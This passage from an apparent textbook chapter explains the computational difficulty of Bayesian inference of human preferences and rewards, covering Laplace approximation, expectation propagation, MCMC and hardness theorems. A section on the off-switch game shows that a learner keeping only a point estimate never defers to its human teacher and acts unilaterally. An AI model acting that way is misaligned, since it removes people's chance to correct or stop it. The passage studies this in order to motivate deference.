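The kitchen robot had to add up four terms, or eight when the model allowed for the teacher missing things. A modest model of a real teacher might have twelve parameters for what the teacher cares about, five for how they use the buttons and three for what they tend to notice. If each parameter can take ten values, there are 10²⁰ joint hypotheses. A computer that evaluates a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years, and one more parameter would raise that to 32,000 years. Storing the probabilities at eight bytes each would take 800 million terabytes.

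Feedback makes the twenty parameters depend on each other. In the kitchen, a single button press made the teacher's wish depend on what the button meant. If the parameters stayed independent after the feedback, the learner could store ten probabilities for each, or 200 numbers in total.

Usually, almost all of the 10²⁰ hypotheses have negligible posterior probability. Approximate methods therefore concentrate on the few that do not, but it is difficult to find those few without checking the rest.

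### Comparisons break the Gaussian form

Suppose a teacher rates an option with a number equal to the weight w plus Gaussian noise, and the learner's prior for w is also Gaussian. The posterior is then Gaussian too. With a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, noise of variance 1 and a rating of 1, the posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Statisticians call such a prior *conjugate* to the likelihood. Even after a thousand ratings, the learner needs to store only a mean and a variance.

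Comparisons do not have this property. Let the teacher choose between two options whose scores differ by w, with β = 1, so that the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the first is σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Let φ(w) be the density of the same Gaussian prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the teacher chooses the first option once, the normalizing constant is

$$Z_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(w)\,\sigma(w)\,dw = \frac{1}{2}$$

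This integral needs no computer. Every w has the same prior density as −w, and σ(w) + σ(−w) = 1, so the two options are equally likely in advance. The symmetry does not help with the posterior mean, or with the constant for two identical choices:

$$E[w \mid \text{one choice}] = 2\int w\,\varphi(w)\,\sigma(w)\,dw \approx 0.41, \qquad Z_2 = \int \varphi(w)\,\sigma(w)^2\,dw \approx 0.29$$

Neither integral has a known closed form. Integration by parts shows that the mean equals 1 − 2Z₂, so one numerical integration gives both. The ratio Z₂/Z₁ is the probability that a teacher who chose the first option once will choose it again, which is 0.59.

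Numerical integration is easy with one weight. Adding up the function at seventeen points, spaced half a unit apart from −4 to 4, gives Z₂ = 0.2934, correct to four digits. But with twenty weights, the same grid has 17²⁰ points, about 4 × 10²⁴. Each comparison between new options also adds a logistic factor to the formula for the unnormalized posterior, and no summary of fixed size can replace these factors.

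Whether the posterior belongs to a known family depends on the exact form of the likelihood. Durante (2018) proved in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* that it does when the normal cumulative distribution function replaces the logistic function. For Boltzmann-rational choices among several actions, Bajgar and colleagues needed the average choice probability when the Q-values are jointly Gaussian, and they report that this integral has no known closed form either.

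### Every likelihood requires a plan

The learner can evaluate the likelihood of a comparison between two paths by adding up the rewards along each, but the likelihood of a demonstration depends on the Q-values, which depend on everything the teacher could do afterwards. The learner therefore has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function to evaluate that likelihood.

The textbook method, value iteration, starts with a rough guess at the Q-values, computes the right-hand side of the Q-value equation from that guess, and repeats with the result. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, cutting the error to a thousandth takes 66 sweeps, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 688.

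In a grid world with 100 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action, a sweep takes 1,600 multiplications and one likelihood takes about 106,000. A learner that tries 100,000 reward functions therefore needs around ten billion multiplications, which take about ten seconds at a billion per second. A world described by twenty on/off features has about a million states, and the same calculation takes 31 hours, or nearly two weeks with γ = 0.99. If the learner receives only camera images of the world, it cannot list the states.

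Stopping the planner early is risky. If it gets the gap between two Q-values wrong by 0.2 and β is 5, the odds between the two actions are off by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If the teacher takes ten such actions and the errors all point the same way, the likelihood ratio is off by a factor of about 22,000.

Bajgar and colleagues point out that calculating rewards from Q-values takes much less computation than calculating Q-values from rewards. The learner finds an action's reward in one step, by subtracting the discounted value of the best next action from the action's Q-value. At the street corner, the right turn has a Q-value of 1.8 and leads to a lane from which the garden is worth 2, so the turn's own reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.

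### A likelihood with its own normalizing constant

If a demonstration counts as one choice among all possible paths, as in the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, the posterior for an observed path ξ is

$$P(R \mid \xi) = \frac{1}{P(\xi)} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(R)} \cdot P(R), \qquad Z(R) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R(\xi')}$$

The exact posterior requires two normalizing constants: P(ξ), a sum over reward functions, and Z(R), a sum over paths. With four moves per step and twenty steps, there are 4²⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion, and the learner has to recompute Z(R) for every candidate R.

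In a small world where each move has only one possible result, the learner can compute Z(R) by working backwards from the last step and reusing partial sums, because the reward of a path is a sum over its steps. For 100 states this takes about 8,000 additions. A robot arm that moves through continuous space has no finite table of states, so researchers approximate Z(R) instead. Jeon and colleagues mention approximations built around the demonstrated path, and importance sampling, which estimates the sum from a weighted random sample of paths.

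Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, explain why the second constant is worse than the first. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods build a chain of samples that in the long run follows the posterior. In the most common version, the algorithm proposes to move from the current hypothesis R to a new one R′, and decides with the help of the ratio of their posterior probabilities. If moves in both directions are equally likely to be proposed, this ratio is

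$$a = \frac{e^{\beta R'(\xi)}\,P(R')}{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\,P(R)} \cdot \frac{Z(R)}{Z(R')}$$

P(ξ) cancels because it is the same for both hypotheses, which is why MCMC can sample from a posterior whose normalizing constant is unknown. Z(R) and Z(R′) differ, so they do not cancel. Murray and colleagues call a posterior *doubly intractable* when an exact answer would take infinitely many steps and each step contains an infeasible computation.

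They also offer a way out, the exchange algorithm. It simulates a new path ξ′ from a teacher who has the proposed reward function R′, and replaces the unknown ratio Z(R)/Z(R′) by

$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi')}}{e^{\beta R'(\xi')}}$$

This estimate from a single path is crude, but the chain still converges to the exact posterior as long as the simulated path is an exact random draw from the teacher's distribution. Some models allow exact draws, but drawing exactly from a trillion weighted paths can be as hard as adding up their weights.

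#### Inverse reward design

The clearest example from preference inference comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their teacher is an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She tests it on terrain with grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may later drive straight through lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat what Alice wrote, the *proxy*, as evidence about what she wants. They assume that she tends to write proxies that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

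$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}, \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi(\tilde w')}\, d\tilde w'$$

Here w̃ is the proxy, w is the vector of true weights, and φ̃ is the vector of average features of a robot that follows the proxy, such as the amount of grass it crosses. The integral is over every proxy Alice might have written, and computing φ̃ for each one requires planning.

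To see what the constant does, suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two proxies, one that sends the robot over dirt and one that sends it over grass. She wrote the first.

| Candidate for what Alice wants | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Numerator | Constant | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt | 2 | 0 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 0.88 |
| Likes both equally | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 0.50 |
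| Likes both very much | 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 40.2 | 0.50 |

The constant keeps the learner from favoring the third candidate just because it assigns high values to everything, so the learner correctly concludes that Alice probably prefers dirt. The training environment has no lava, so changing the weight on lava changes neither the numerator nor the constant. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, and a cautious robot will avoid lava because it has no evidence that lava is safe.

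Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the constant in two ways. The first replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The learner can plan once for each sampled proxy and reuse the resulting features for every candidate w, but the sample has to cover the relevant behavior. If every sampled proxy in the example led over dirt, the first two candidates would tie, and the learner would miss the evidence that Alice prefers dirt. The second integrates over the robot's possible paths instead of over proxies. This amounts to treating Alice's proxy as if she had given β demonstrations of the behavior it produces.

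In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) apply the same likelihood to designers who write a separate proxy for each training environment. They estimate the inner constant by random sampling, then run MCMC with that estimate. In their user studies, designing rewards separately took 51% less time on average than finding one reward function for all environments. In new test environments, the gap between the resulting robots' reward and the best possible reward was also 70% smaller. An approximate constant can thus be good enough to act on. However, the studies measured behavior, and a robot can behave well even if its posterior is inaccurate. Murray and colleagues warn that an MCMC chain with approximate constants generally converges to the wrong distribution.

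Not all feedback causes this problem. The inner sum has only two terms for a comparison and one term per available action for a demonstration scored action by action, although *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes inference from several types of feedback as generally doubly intractable. With few actions, planning takes most of the computation needed for a demonstration's likelihood.

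### An unknown β bends the posterior

Suppose an option's reward is the weighted sum of its features. If there is only one feature, with weight w, and its value is 1 higher for the first of two options, the probability of choosing the first is σ(βw). Scaling β has the same effect on choices as scaling w, so a learner that does not know β can infer only the product βw.

Hypotheses that fit the data equally well lie along a curve when β is plotted against w. Suppose the teacher chose the first option in 88 of 100 comparisons, which suggests that the product βw is about 2. The points (β = 0.5, w = 4) and (β = 4, w = 0.5) then fit equally well. The point halfway between them, (2.25, 2.25), has a product of about 5.1, which makes the 12 choices of the second option so improbable that the likelihood is about 50 billion times lower. A Gaussian cannot follow this curve because its contours are elliptical,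 and a sampler that takes small straight steps can only move along it slowly.

The likelihood is the same at every point on the ridge, so the relative posterior probabilities of these points depend only on the prior. Doubling all the rewards in a single reward function does not change the best plan. But the scale matters when the learner averages over hypotheses, because one with rewards four times as large counts four times as much in the average.

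If β is known, the picture is far better. For the same comparisons, with xᵢ the feature difference in comparison i and a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the second derivative of the log posterior is

$$\frac{d^2}{dw^2}\log P(w \mid D) = -1 - \beta^2 \sum_i x_i^2\,\sigma(\beta w x_i)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta w x_i)\bigr)$$

This is always negative, so the log posterior curves downward everywhere, a property called *log-concavity*, and has exactly one peak. A hill-climbing algorithm will reach it. The same holds for many weights and for choices among any fixed set of paths. It even holds for inverse reward design when β is known, although the constant is hard to compute.

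When demonstrations are scored with Q-values, however, the best plan changes with the weights. These changes can create additional peaks even if rewards are linear and β is known, which fits with the several peaks that Ramachandran and Amir describe.

To remove the ridge, the learner needs outside information about scale. It can fix the overall size of the weights by convention or measure β beforehand. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), measuring β requires a calibration task with a known reward function, which is how Ghosal and colleagues estimated it. Even a good estimate of β cannot distinguish reward functions that predict the same behavior for reasons other than scale.

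Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for language model training. In their model, each answer has a mean quality r and a standard deviation s, which represents disagreement among readers. The probability that readers prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. Multiplying every r and every s by the same positive number changes nothing, so comparisons cannot fix the scale. The remedy is to ask two further questions about individual answers: is this answer better than a low threshold τ₁, and is it better than a high threshold τ₂? If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of "yes", and zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), then

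$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 97.7% of readers put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 0.5 and r = 1. Existing data sets rarely contain these extra labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Their method therefore learns the scale of those models, which may differ from human readers'.

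### Hardness theorems

A cleverer algorithm probably cannot avoid all these obstacles in every case. A joint hypothesis can be represented well as a *Bayesian network*, which is a diagram of random variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability table for each variable. Here the arrows run from the teacher's wishes, habits and beliefs to the observed signal. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, would also solve thousands of other problems for which most experts believe no such algorithm exists.

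The proof, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, rests on the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Imagine a teacher with 50 yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to be yes or no. The teacher presses plus exactly when a long list of conditions holds, such as "wants the window open or the fan on" and "wants the fan off or the door closed". The probability of a plus is then

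$$P(\text{plus}) = \frac{\text{number of combinations that meet every condition}}{2^{50}}$$

This is above zero only if some combination meets all the conditions. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, which has no known fast solution.

Approximating the posterior is also NP-hard, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. A small change to the puzzle shows why. The teacher now also presses plus by accident with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the learner, seeing a plus, must estimate the probability that the teacher meant it. If no combination meets the conditions, that probability is 0. If even one does, its prior probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ is vastly larger than the chance of an accident, so the posterior probability is nearly 1. A learner that can guarantee an error below 0.49 can tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle.

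Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* states that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an absolute error of any fixed size below 1/2 for a conditional probability. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so in the worst case no efficient algorithm is reliably better than that. The result holds even with a single observed variable and at most three arrows into each variable. It extends to randomized algorithms under a slightly stronger assumption that complexity theorists also believe.

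Observed feedback makes the approximation hard. Before seeing any feedback, the learner can estimate the probability of a signal by simulating 2,000 random teachers and counting how many give it, with an error below 0.05 at least 95% of the time. To estimate a posterior this way, it has to discard every simulated teacher whose feedback differs from the real feedback. After 100 button presses, each with two equally likely outcomes, about one simulation in 10³⁰ is left.

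### Does approximation cure intractability?

Finding the most probable explanation, the hypothesis that best accounts for a set of observations, is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds any given threshold between 0 and 1. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij used this example to respond to some cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. These scientists answer the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by saying that the brain approximates it, an answer the paper calls mathematically unfounded. In *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout later considered four notions of a good approximation, including closeness in value and closeness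 in rank, and argued that all four are intractable in general.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that sampling algorithms often run fast and give good answers, which might seem to count against the intractability results. They argue that such algorithms succeed because they are run on a subset of inputs for which the problem was already tractable. They ask modelers to state how the inputs are restricted and to prove that the restriction makes the problem tractable.

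The hardness theorems describe the worst case. They show that any efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but not that teachers resemble those networks. The puzzle above needed a teacher who almost never presses plus by accident. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, proved that efficient approximation is possible when a network contains no such extreme probabilities. Their condition depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest probability that a variable's value can have as its causes change. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher who compares two options one point apart, this ratio is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. A noisier teacher is therefore easier to handle in this respect, although each answer carries less information. However, Kwisthout notes that the guarantee also requires a bound on the number of observed variables, and a long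 record of feedback exceeds any small bound.

The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof than about the mathematics. A designer who wants a guarantee for a learner has to find a restriction that real teachers satisfy. The best-known restriction is low *treewidth*, which means that the network is close to a simple branching tree. Exact inference is fast if treewidth is small and each variable has few possible values.

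Suppose that a robot does 100 chores, that the teacher wants each done in one of two ways, and that the teacher presses plus or minus once per chore. The teacher uses the buttons either for approval or for encouragement throughout. There are 2¹⁰¹ joint hypotheses, but once the meaning of the buttons is fixed, the chores are independent:

$$P(D) = \sum_{\Omega} P(\Omega) \prod_{j=1}^{100} \sum_{u_j} P(u_j)\,P(f_j \mid u_j, \Omega)$$

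where uⱼ is the wish for chore j and fⱼ is the button press that followed. The learner needs only 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 terms, and the result is exact. Each further yes-or-no factor that affects all the chores, such as whether the teacher is in a hurry, doubles the work. With ten such factors in total, the sum has about 205,000 terms, which is still easy. With sixty, it has more than 10²⁰.

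## Gaussian approximations for pairwise comparisons

Comparisons with a known feedback mapping are the easiest case for approximation. The posterior has a single peak, so a Gaussian may approximate it well, and fitting one requires only a mean and a covariance. The accuracy of the approximation depends on where the learner centers the Gaussian and how wide the Gaussian is.

### A prior over whole utility functions

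The examples so far gave each feature of an option a weight. That fails for someone who likes one room temperature for exercise, another for work and a third for rest, since no single weight on temperature produces three favorites. A *Gaussian process* avoids the problem by putting a prior on the utility function f itself. For any finite list of options, it treats their utilities as jointly Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on how similar the options are. A common choice is

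$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly utility can change. If ℓ is 2°C, the utilities of 20°C and 21°C have a correlation of 0.88, while those of 20°C and 24°C have a correlation of only 0.14.

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this prior with a likelihood for comparisons. They assume that the teacher perceives each utility with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and picks whichever option seems better. The noise on the difference then has variance 2σ², so the probability that the teacher prefers v to u is

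$$P(v \succ u \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(v)-f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. Statisticians call this a *probit* likelihood. It behaves much like the Bradley-Terry model: with σ = 1, a lead of 1 point wins 76% of the time instead of 73%.

Suppose that a teacher with σ = 1 prefers 20°C to 16°C, and that the learner has no other data. The expected utilities, all zero beforehand, become

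| Temperature | 16°C | 18°C | 20°C | 21°C | 24°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The answer raises the estimate for 21°C almost as much as the estimate for 20°C, although the teacher never mentioned 21°C. The estimate for 18°C stays at zero because 18°C is equally similar to the winner and the loser.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, centers a Gaussian there, and uses the curvature at the peak to set the width. In the earlier example, with one weight w, a standard Gaussian prior and one choice of the first option under the Bradley-Terry model, the log posterior is −w²/2 + ln σ(w) plus a constant. Here σ(w) is the logistic function, not the noise level.

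1. Find the peak. The slope is −w + 1 − σ(w), which is zero at w = 0.40. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to move, gets there from w = 0 in a single step of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.
2. Measure the curvature. The second derivative at the peak is −(1 + 0.40 × 0.60) = −1.24.
3. Invert it. The variance is 1/1.24 = 0.81.

The approximation is a Gaussian with mean 0.40 and variance 0.81. Numerical integration gives exact values of about 0.41 and 0.83. The approximate mean is slightly low because the posterior is skewed. The teacher's choice is strong evidence against large negative weights but almost no evidence against large positive ones, so the right tail is longer and pulls the true mean above the peak.

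With many options, the same three steps apply to a vector of utilities. Chu and Ghahramani minimize the negative log posterior

$$S(f) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ln \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f$$

where Σ is the prior covariance matrix and zₖ is the scaled utility difference in comparison k. They prove that S is convex, so the posterior has a single peak with the probit likelihood too. The approximate posterior has covariance (Σ⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ contains the second derivatives of the first sum at the peak.

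The Laplace approximation also estimates the normalizing constant. In the one-weight example, the estimate is 0.496 and the exact value is 0.5. Chu and Ghahramani use this estimate to choose the length scale and noise level that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Their learner therefore has a posterior over utilities but only a point estimate of how reliable the teacher is. They note that averaging over the length scale and noise level would be more fully Bayesian but might take too much computation.

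Most of the computing time goes to matrix algebra, and it grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, not the number of comparisons. In a test on 201 medical documents, the computing time stayed almost flat as the number of training pairs rose from 100 to 1,000, while the time for a support vector machine grew roughly with the number of pairs to the power of 2.2. Chu and Ghahramani compared the two methods on five data sets, and theirs was significantly better at predicting new comparisons on three of them. On computer performance, for example, it got 12.1% of pairs wrong, against 15.3% for the support vector machine. However, these comparisons came from recorded numbers such as house prices, not from human judgments, and a low error rate doesn't show that the posterior has the right width.

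The Laplace approximation can get both the center and the width of the posterior badly wrong when the teacher is very reliable. In the one-weight example, replacing the logistic likelihood with Φ(w/0.1) models a teacher who almost never picks the worse option. One choice then nearly rules out negative weights, and the posterior looks like the right half of a bell curve. Its peak is close to the sharp drop at zero and far from most of the probability. The Laplace approximation gives a mean of 0.24 and a variance of 0.15, while the exact values are 0.79 and 0.37, so the learner underestimates the preference and is too confident in its estimate.

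### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation, which Thomas Minka introduced in 2001, fits the mean and variance instead of the peak and curvature. It replaces each likelihood factor with a Gaussian factor, so that the product of the prior and all the factors is Gaussian too. The learner starts with flat factors and then repeats four steps for each comparison in turn:

1. Remove that comparison's Gaussian factor from the current approximation.
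2. Multiply what is left by the true likelihood of the comparison.
3. Compute the mean and variance of this product, which is no longer Gaussian.
4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that gives the approximation the same mean and variance.

The third step takes little computation because a comparison depends on only one number, the difference between two utilities. With a probit likelihood, the step has an explicit formula. The learner has to go through the comparisons several times because changing one factor changes the context in which it fitted the others.

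The method is constructed to match the exact mean and variance after a single comparison, including the 0.79 and 0.37 for the very reliable teacher, so approximation error can first appear with two comparisons. Suppose the original Bradley-Terry teacher chooses the first option twice. Fitting each factor once gives a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.71. Refitting the first factor to account for the second changes the variance to 0.72, and further refitting barely changes the numbers.

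| Method | Mean, variance after one choice | Mean, variance after two choices |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (peak only) | 0.40, 0 | 0.67, 0 |
| Laplace | 0.40, 0.81 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.41, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.72 |
| Exact | 0.41, 0.83 | 0.70, 0.72 |

Chu and Ghahramani used only the Laplace approximation for comparisons. In *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression* (2005), they derived both methods for a related kind of feedback, in which people sort items into ordered categories.

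Expectation propagation matches the posterior's center and spread, but its answer is still a symmetric Gaussian. It therefore cannot represent the longer right tail.

### An exact answer that still needs sampling

With a probit likelihood, the learner can write down the exact posterior, including its asymmetry. Durante's theorem covers a fixed set of weights. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) describes the counterpart for functions, a *skew Gaussian process*, which adds parameters for asymmetry to the Gaussian process.

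The reason lies in how the probit teacher chooses. For comparison k, let gₖ be the utility difference plus the teacher's noise:

$$g_k = f(v_k) - f(u_k) + \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim N(0, 2\sigma^2)$$

The teacher picks vₖ exactly when gₖ is positive. Before any feedback, the utilities and all the gₖ are jointly Gaussian. Learning from m comparisons therefore means conditioning a Gaussian on m of its components being positive:

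$$p(f \mid D) = \frac{N(f; 0, \Sigma)\,\prod_{k=1}^{m}\Phi(z_k)}{P(g_1 > 0, \ldots, g_m > 0)}$$

The numerator is easy to evaluate. The denominator is the probability that m correlated Gaussian variables are all positive. For one comparison it is 1/2, and for two it is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation between g₁ and g₂. For four or more comparisons, no general formula in elementary functions exists. With thirty comparisons, the denominator is a thirty-dimensional integral, and computing the posterior mean of a single utility generally requires an integral of the same dimension.

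The posterior has a closed form only if this multivariate probability counts as a standard function, as Φ does. Computers can evaluate Φ almost instantly but have to estimate the thirty-dimensional version by random sampling.

The formula does make sampling easier. The learner can first draw values for the gₖ from a Gaussian restricted to positive numbers. Given those values, the utilities follow an ordinary Gaussian, just as if the teacher had supplied numerical ratings. The restricted draw is the hard part, because drawing from the unrestricted Gaussian and discarding every attempt with a negative number would waste nearly all the attempts, as it did with the simulated teachers in the previous section. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite an efficient sampler that rejects nothing as one of their reasons for using Gaussian processes.

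### Whether to act or to ask

The three approximations agree closely in the small examples, but a learner needs a posterior to make decisions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tests them in an assistance game, where a robot learns a person's utility function from comparisons and then decides whether to involve the person again. The game builds on the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

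The learner has thought of a new option x that might improve on the status quo o. It can carry out x at once, do nothing, or defer to the teacher, who then either allows x or switches the learner off and keeps o. The teacher's final decision is as noisy as the comparisons. Let d be the utility of x minus the utility of o, and let the learner's posterior for d be Gaussian with mean M and variance q². Measured relative to keeping o, the three actions have expected values

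$$\text{act: } M, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0, \qquad \text{defer: } M\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{s}\right) + \frac{q^2}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{M}{s}\right)$$

where s² = q² + 2σ² and φ is the standard Gaussian density.

A learner with a point estimate sets q² to zero, so the last term disappears and deferring is worth MΦ(M/s). This is less than M when M is positive, so acting is better, and less than zero when M is negative, so doing nothing is better. Apart from an exact tie at M = 0, such a learner never defers to a teacher who makes mistakes, because it treats its own estimate as the truth and the teacher can only introduce errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal if the learner is uncertain and the teacher never errs. If the learner is uncertain and the teacher is fallible, the best choice depends on the parameter values.

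The teacher in the earlier example preferred 20°C to 16°C. The heating is now set to 24°C, and the learner considers turning it down to 20°C.

| Learner's posterior | Turn it down now | Ask first | Leave it at 24°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Laplace | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Exact (skew Gaussian) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0 |

With the point estimate, the learner turns the heating down without asking. With each of the other three, it asks, because one comparison with 16°C gives it little information about 24°C. As the learner collects more comparisons, its uncertainty shrinks and asking loses its advantage. If the mean stayed at 0.30, acting would be better once the variance fell below about 0.5.

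The table also shows why small errors in the posterior rarely change the decision here. Suppose the learner incurs a penalty for interrupting the teacher. Under the exact posterior, the learner should ask if the penalty is below about 0.21, and under the Laplace approximation, if it is below about 0.22. The decisions therefore differ only when the penalty is between these values. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that with any such penalty, a learner without uncertainty never asks, even if the teacher is infallible.

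#### The experiment

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon first reported their experiment in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025). In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process with a random length scale and variance, and used it to generate 30 noisy comparisons with σ = 1. The learner then computed its posterior in four ways and chose the best of the three actions under each.

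| Method | What the learner keeps | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The peak only | Lowest | Never deferred in 1,000 runs |
| Laplace | Peak and curvature | Second lowest | Close to the skew process |
| Expectation propagation | Matched mean and covariance | Second highest | Close to the skew process |
| Skew Gaussian process | Samples from the exact posterior | Highest | Closest to the optimal decisions |

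Benavoli and colleagues plot how often each method chose each action, and describe the differences among the last three methods as relatively small. They conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty. They compare the point estimate to a neural network trained with regularization, and advise against building assistants on models that output only point predictions.

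The zero for the point estimate follows from the theorem, so the simulations mainly add evidence about the other three methods, and that evidence is encouraging but limited. Two methods can choose each action equally often and still disagree in individual cases, and the shares do not measure how much utility is lost through a wrong choice. The simulated teacher also followed the learner's model of preferences and noise, so the experiment measures the error due to approximation but not the effect of a wrong model of the teacher. Finally, noisy comparisons suit the Laplace approximation, which did worst above when the teacher was nearly infallible.

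Benavoli and colleagues also use the result to answer critics who object that Bayesian updating is NP-hard, arguing that approximate updating is still better than having no measure of uncertainty. This is a fair answer for the problem they tested, but it doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because the experiment covers only a restricted class of problems. With a known probit mapping, the posterior is log-concave, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for sampling from log-concave distributions. A problem with an unknown feedback mapping would fall outside this class. Kwisthout and colleagues ask modelers to state restrictions of this kind.

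### Keeping the number of options small

Even the Laplace approximation requires a lot of computation when the options are combinations of settings. A walking robot with six adjustable parameters and ten levels for each has a million possible gaits. Their covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations.

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for tuning robots, avoids this by inferring utilities for only a few actions at a time. In each round, it draws a random line through the best action found so far and computes the Laplace posterior for the actions on that line and all the actions already tried. It then draws a utility function at random from this posterior and tries the action that scores highest, a method called Thompson sampling. The person compares the new behavior with earlier ones. With ten actions on the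 line and fifty already tried, the matrix has 60 rows instead of a million.

The likelihood depends only on the utilities of actions the person has compared. As long as the subset includes all of those, the Laplace approximation gives its members the same means and covariances as it would with all million actions. The restriction's only drawback is that the robot cannot pick an action off the line in that round.

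Tucker and colleagues let the person compare behaviors, suggest improvements, and sort behaviors into ordered categories. In simulations with 50 runs per condition, each additional type of feedback improved learning. The logistic function also worked better than the probit, which they attribute to its heavier tails. With σ = 1, the probability of a person choosing an option that is 5 points worse is 0.0002 under the probit model and 0.007 under the Bradley-Terry model. A single mistaken choice therefore distorts the probit learner's estimates more. Researchers have used early versions of the toolbox to tune an exoskeleton's gait for its wearer's comfort and to adjust the controllers of two-legged and four-legged robots.

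## Sampling reward functions from demonstrations

Demonstrations can give the posterior several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) makes no assumptions about the posterior's shape. It produces a long list of reward functions, and the fraction of the list that falls in any region of the hypothesis space is approximately that region's posterior probability. The learner can then estimate any average over the posterior by averaging over the list.

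### One step of the chain

At the street corner, let the bakery be worth 0.8 and the garden an unknown amount g, so that the right turn has a Q-value of 0.9g. The prior for g is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and a teacher with β = 1 has turned right on two mornings. The chain is currently at g = 2. One step works as follows:

1. Propose a change. The algorithm adds a random number to the current value and gets, say, g = 1.
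2. Multiply prior by likelihood for both values.
3. Accept or reject. The algorithm divides the new product by the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and if it stays, the old value goes on the list again.

| Value of g | Prior, relative to its peak | Probability of two right turns | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (current) | 0.607 | 0.534 | 0.324 |
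| 1 (proposed) | 1.000 | 0.276 | 0.276 |

The ratio is 0.276/0.324 = 0.85, so the chain moves to g = 1 with probability 0.85. The normalizing constant cancels from the ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

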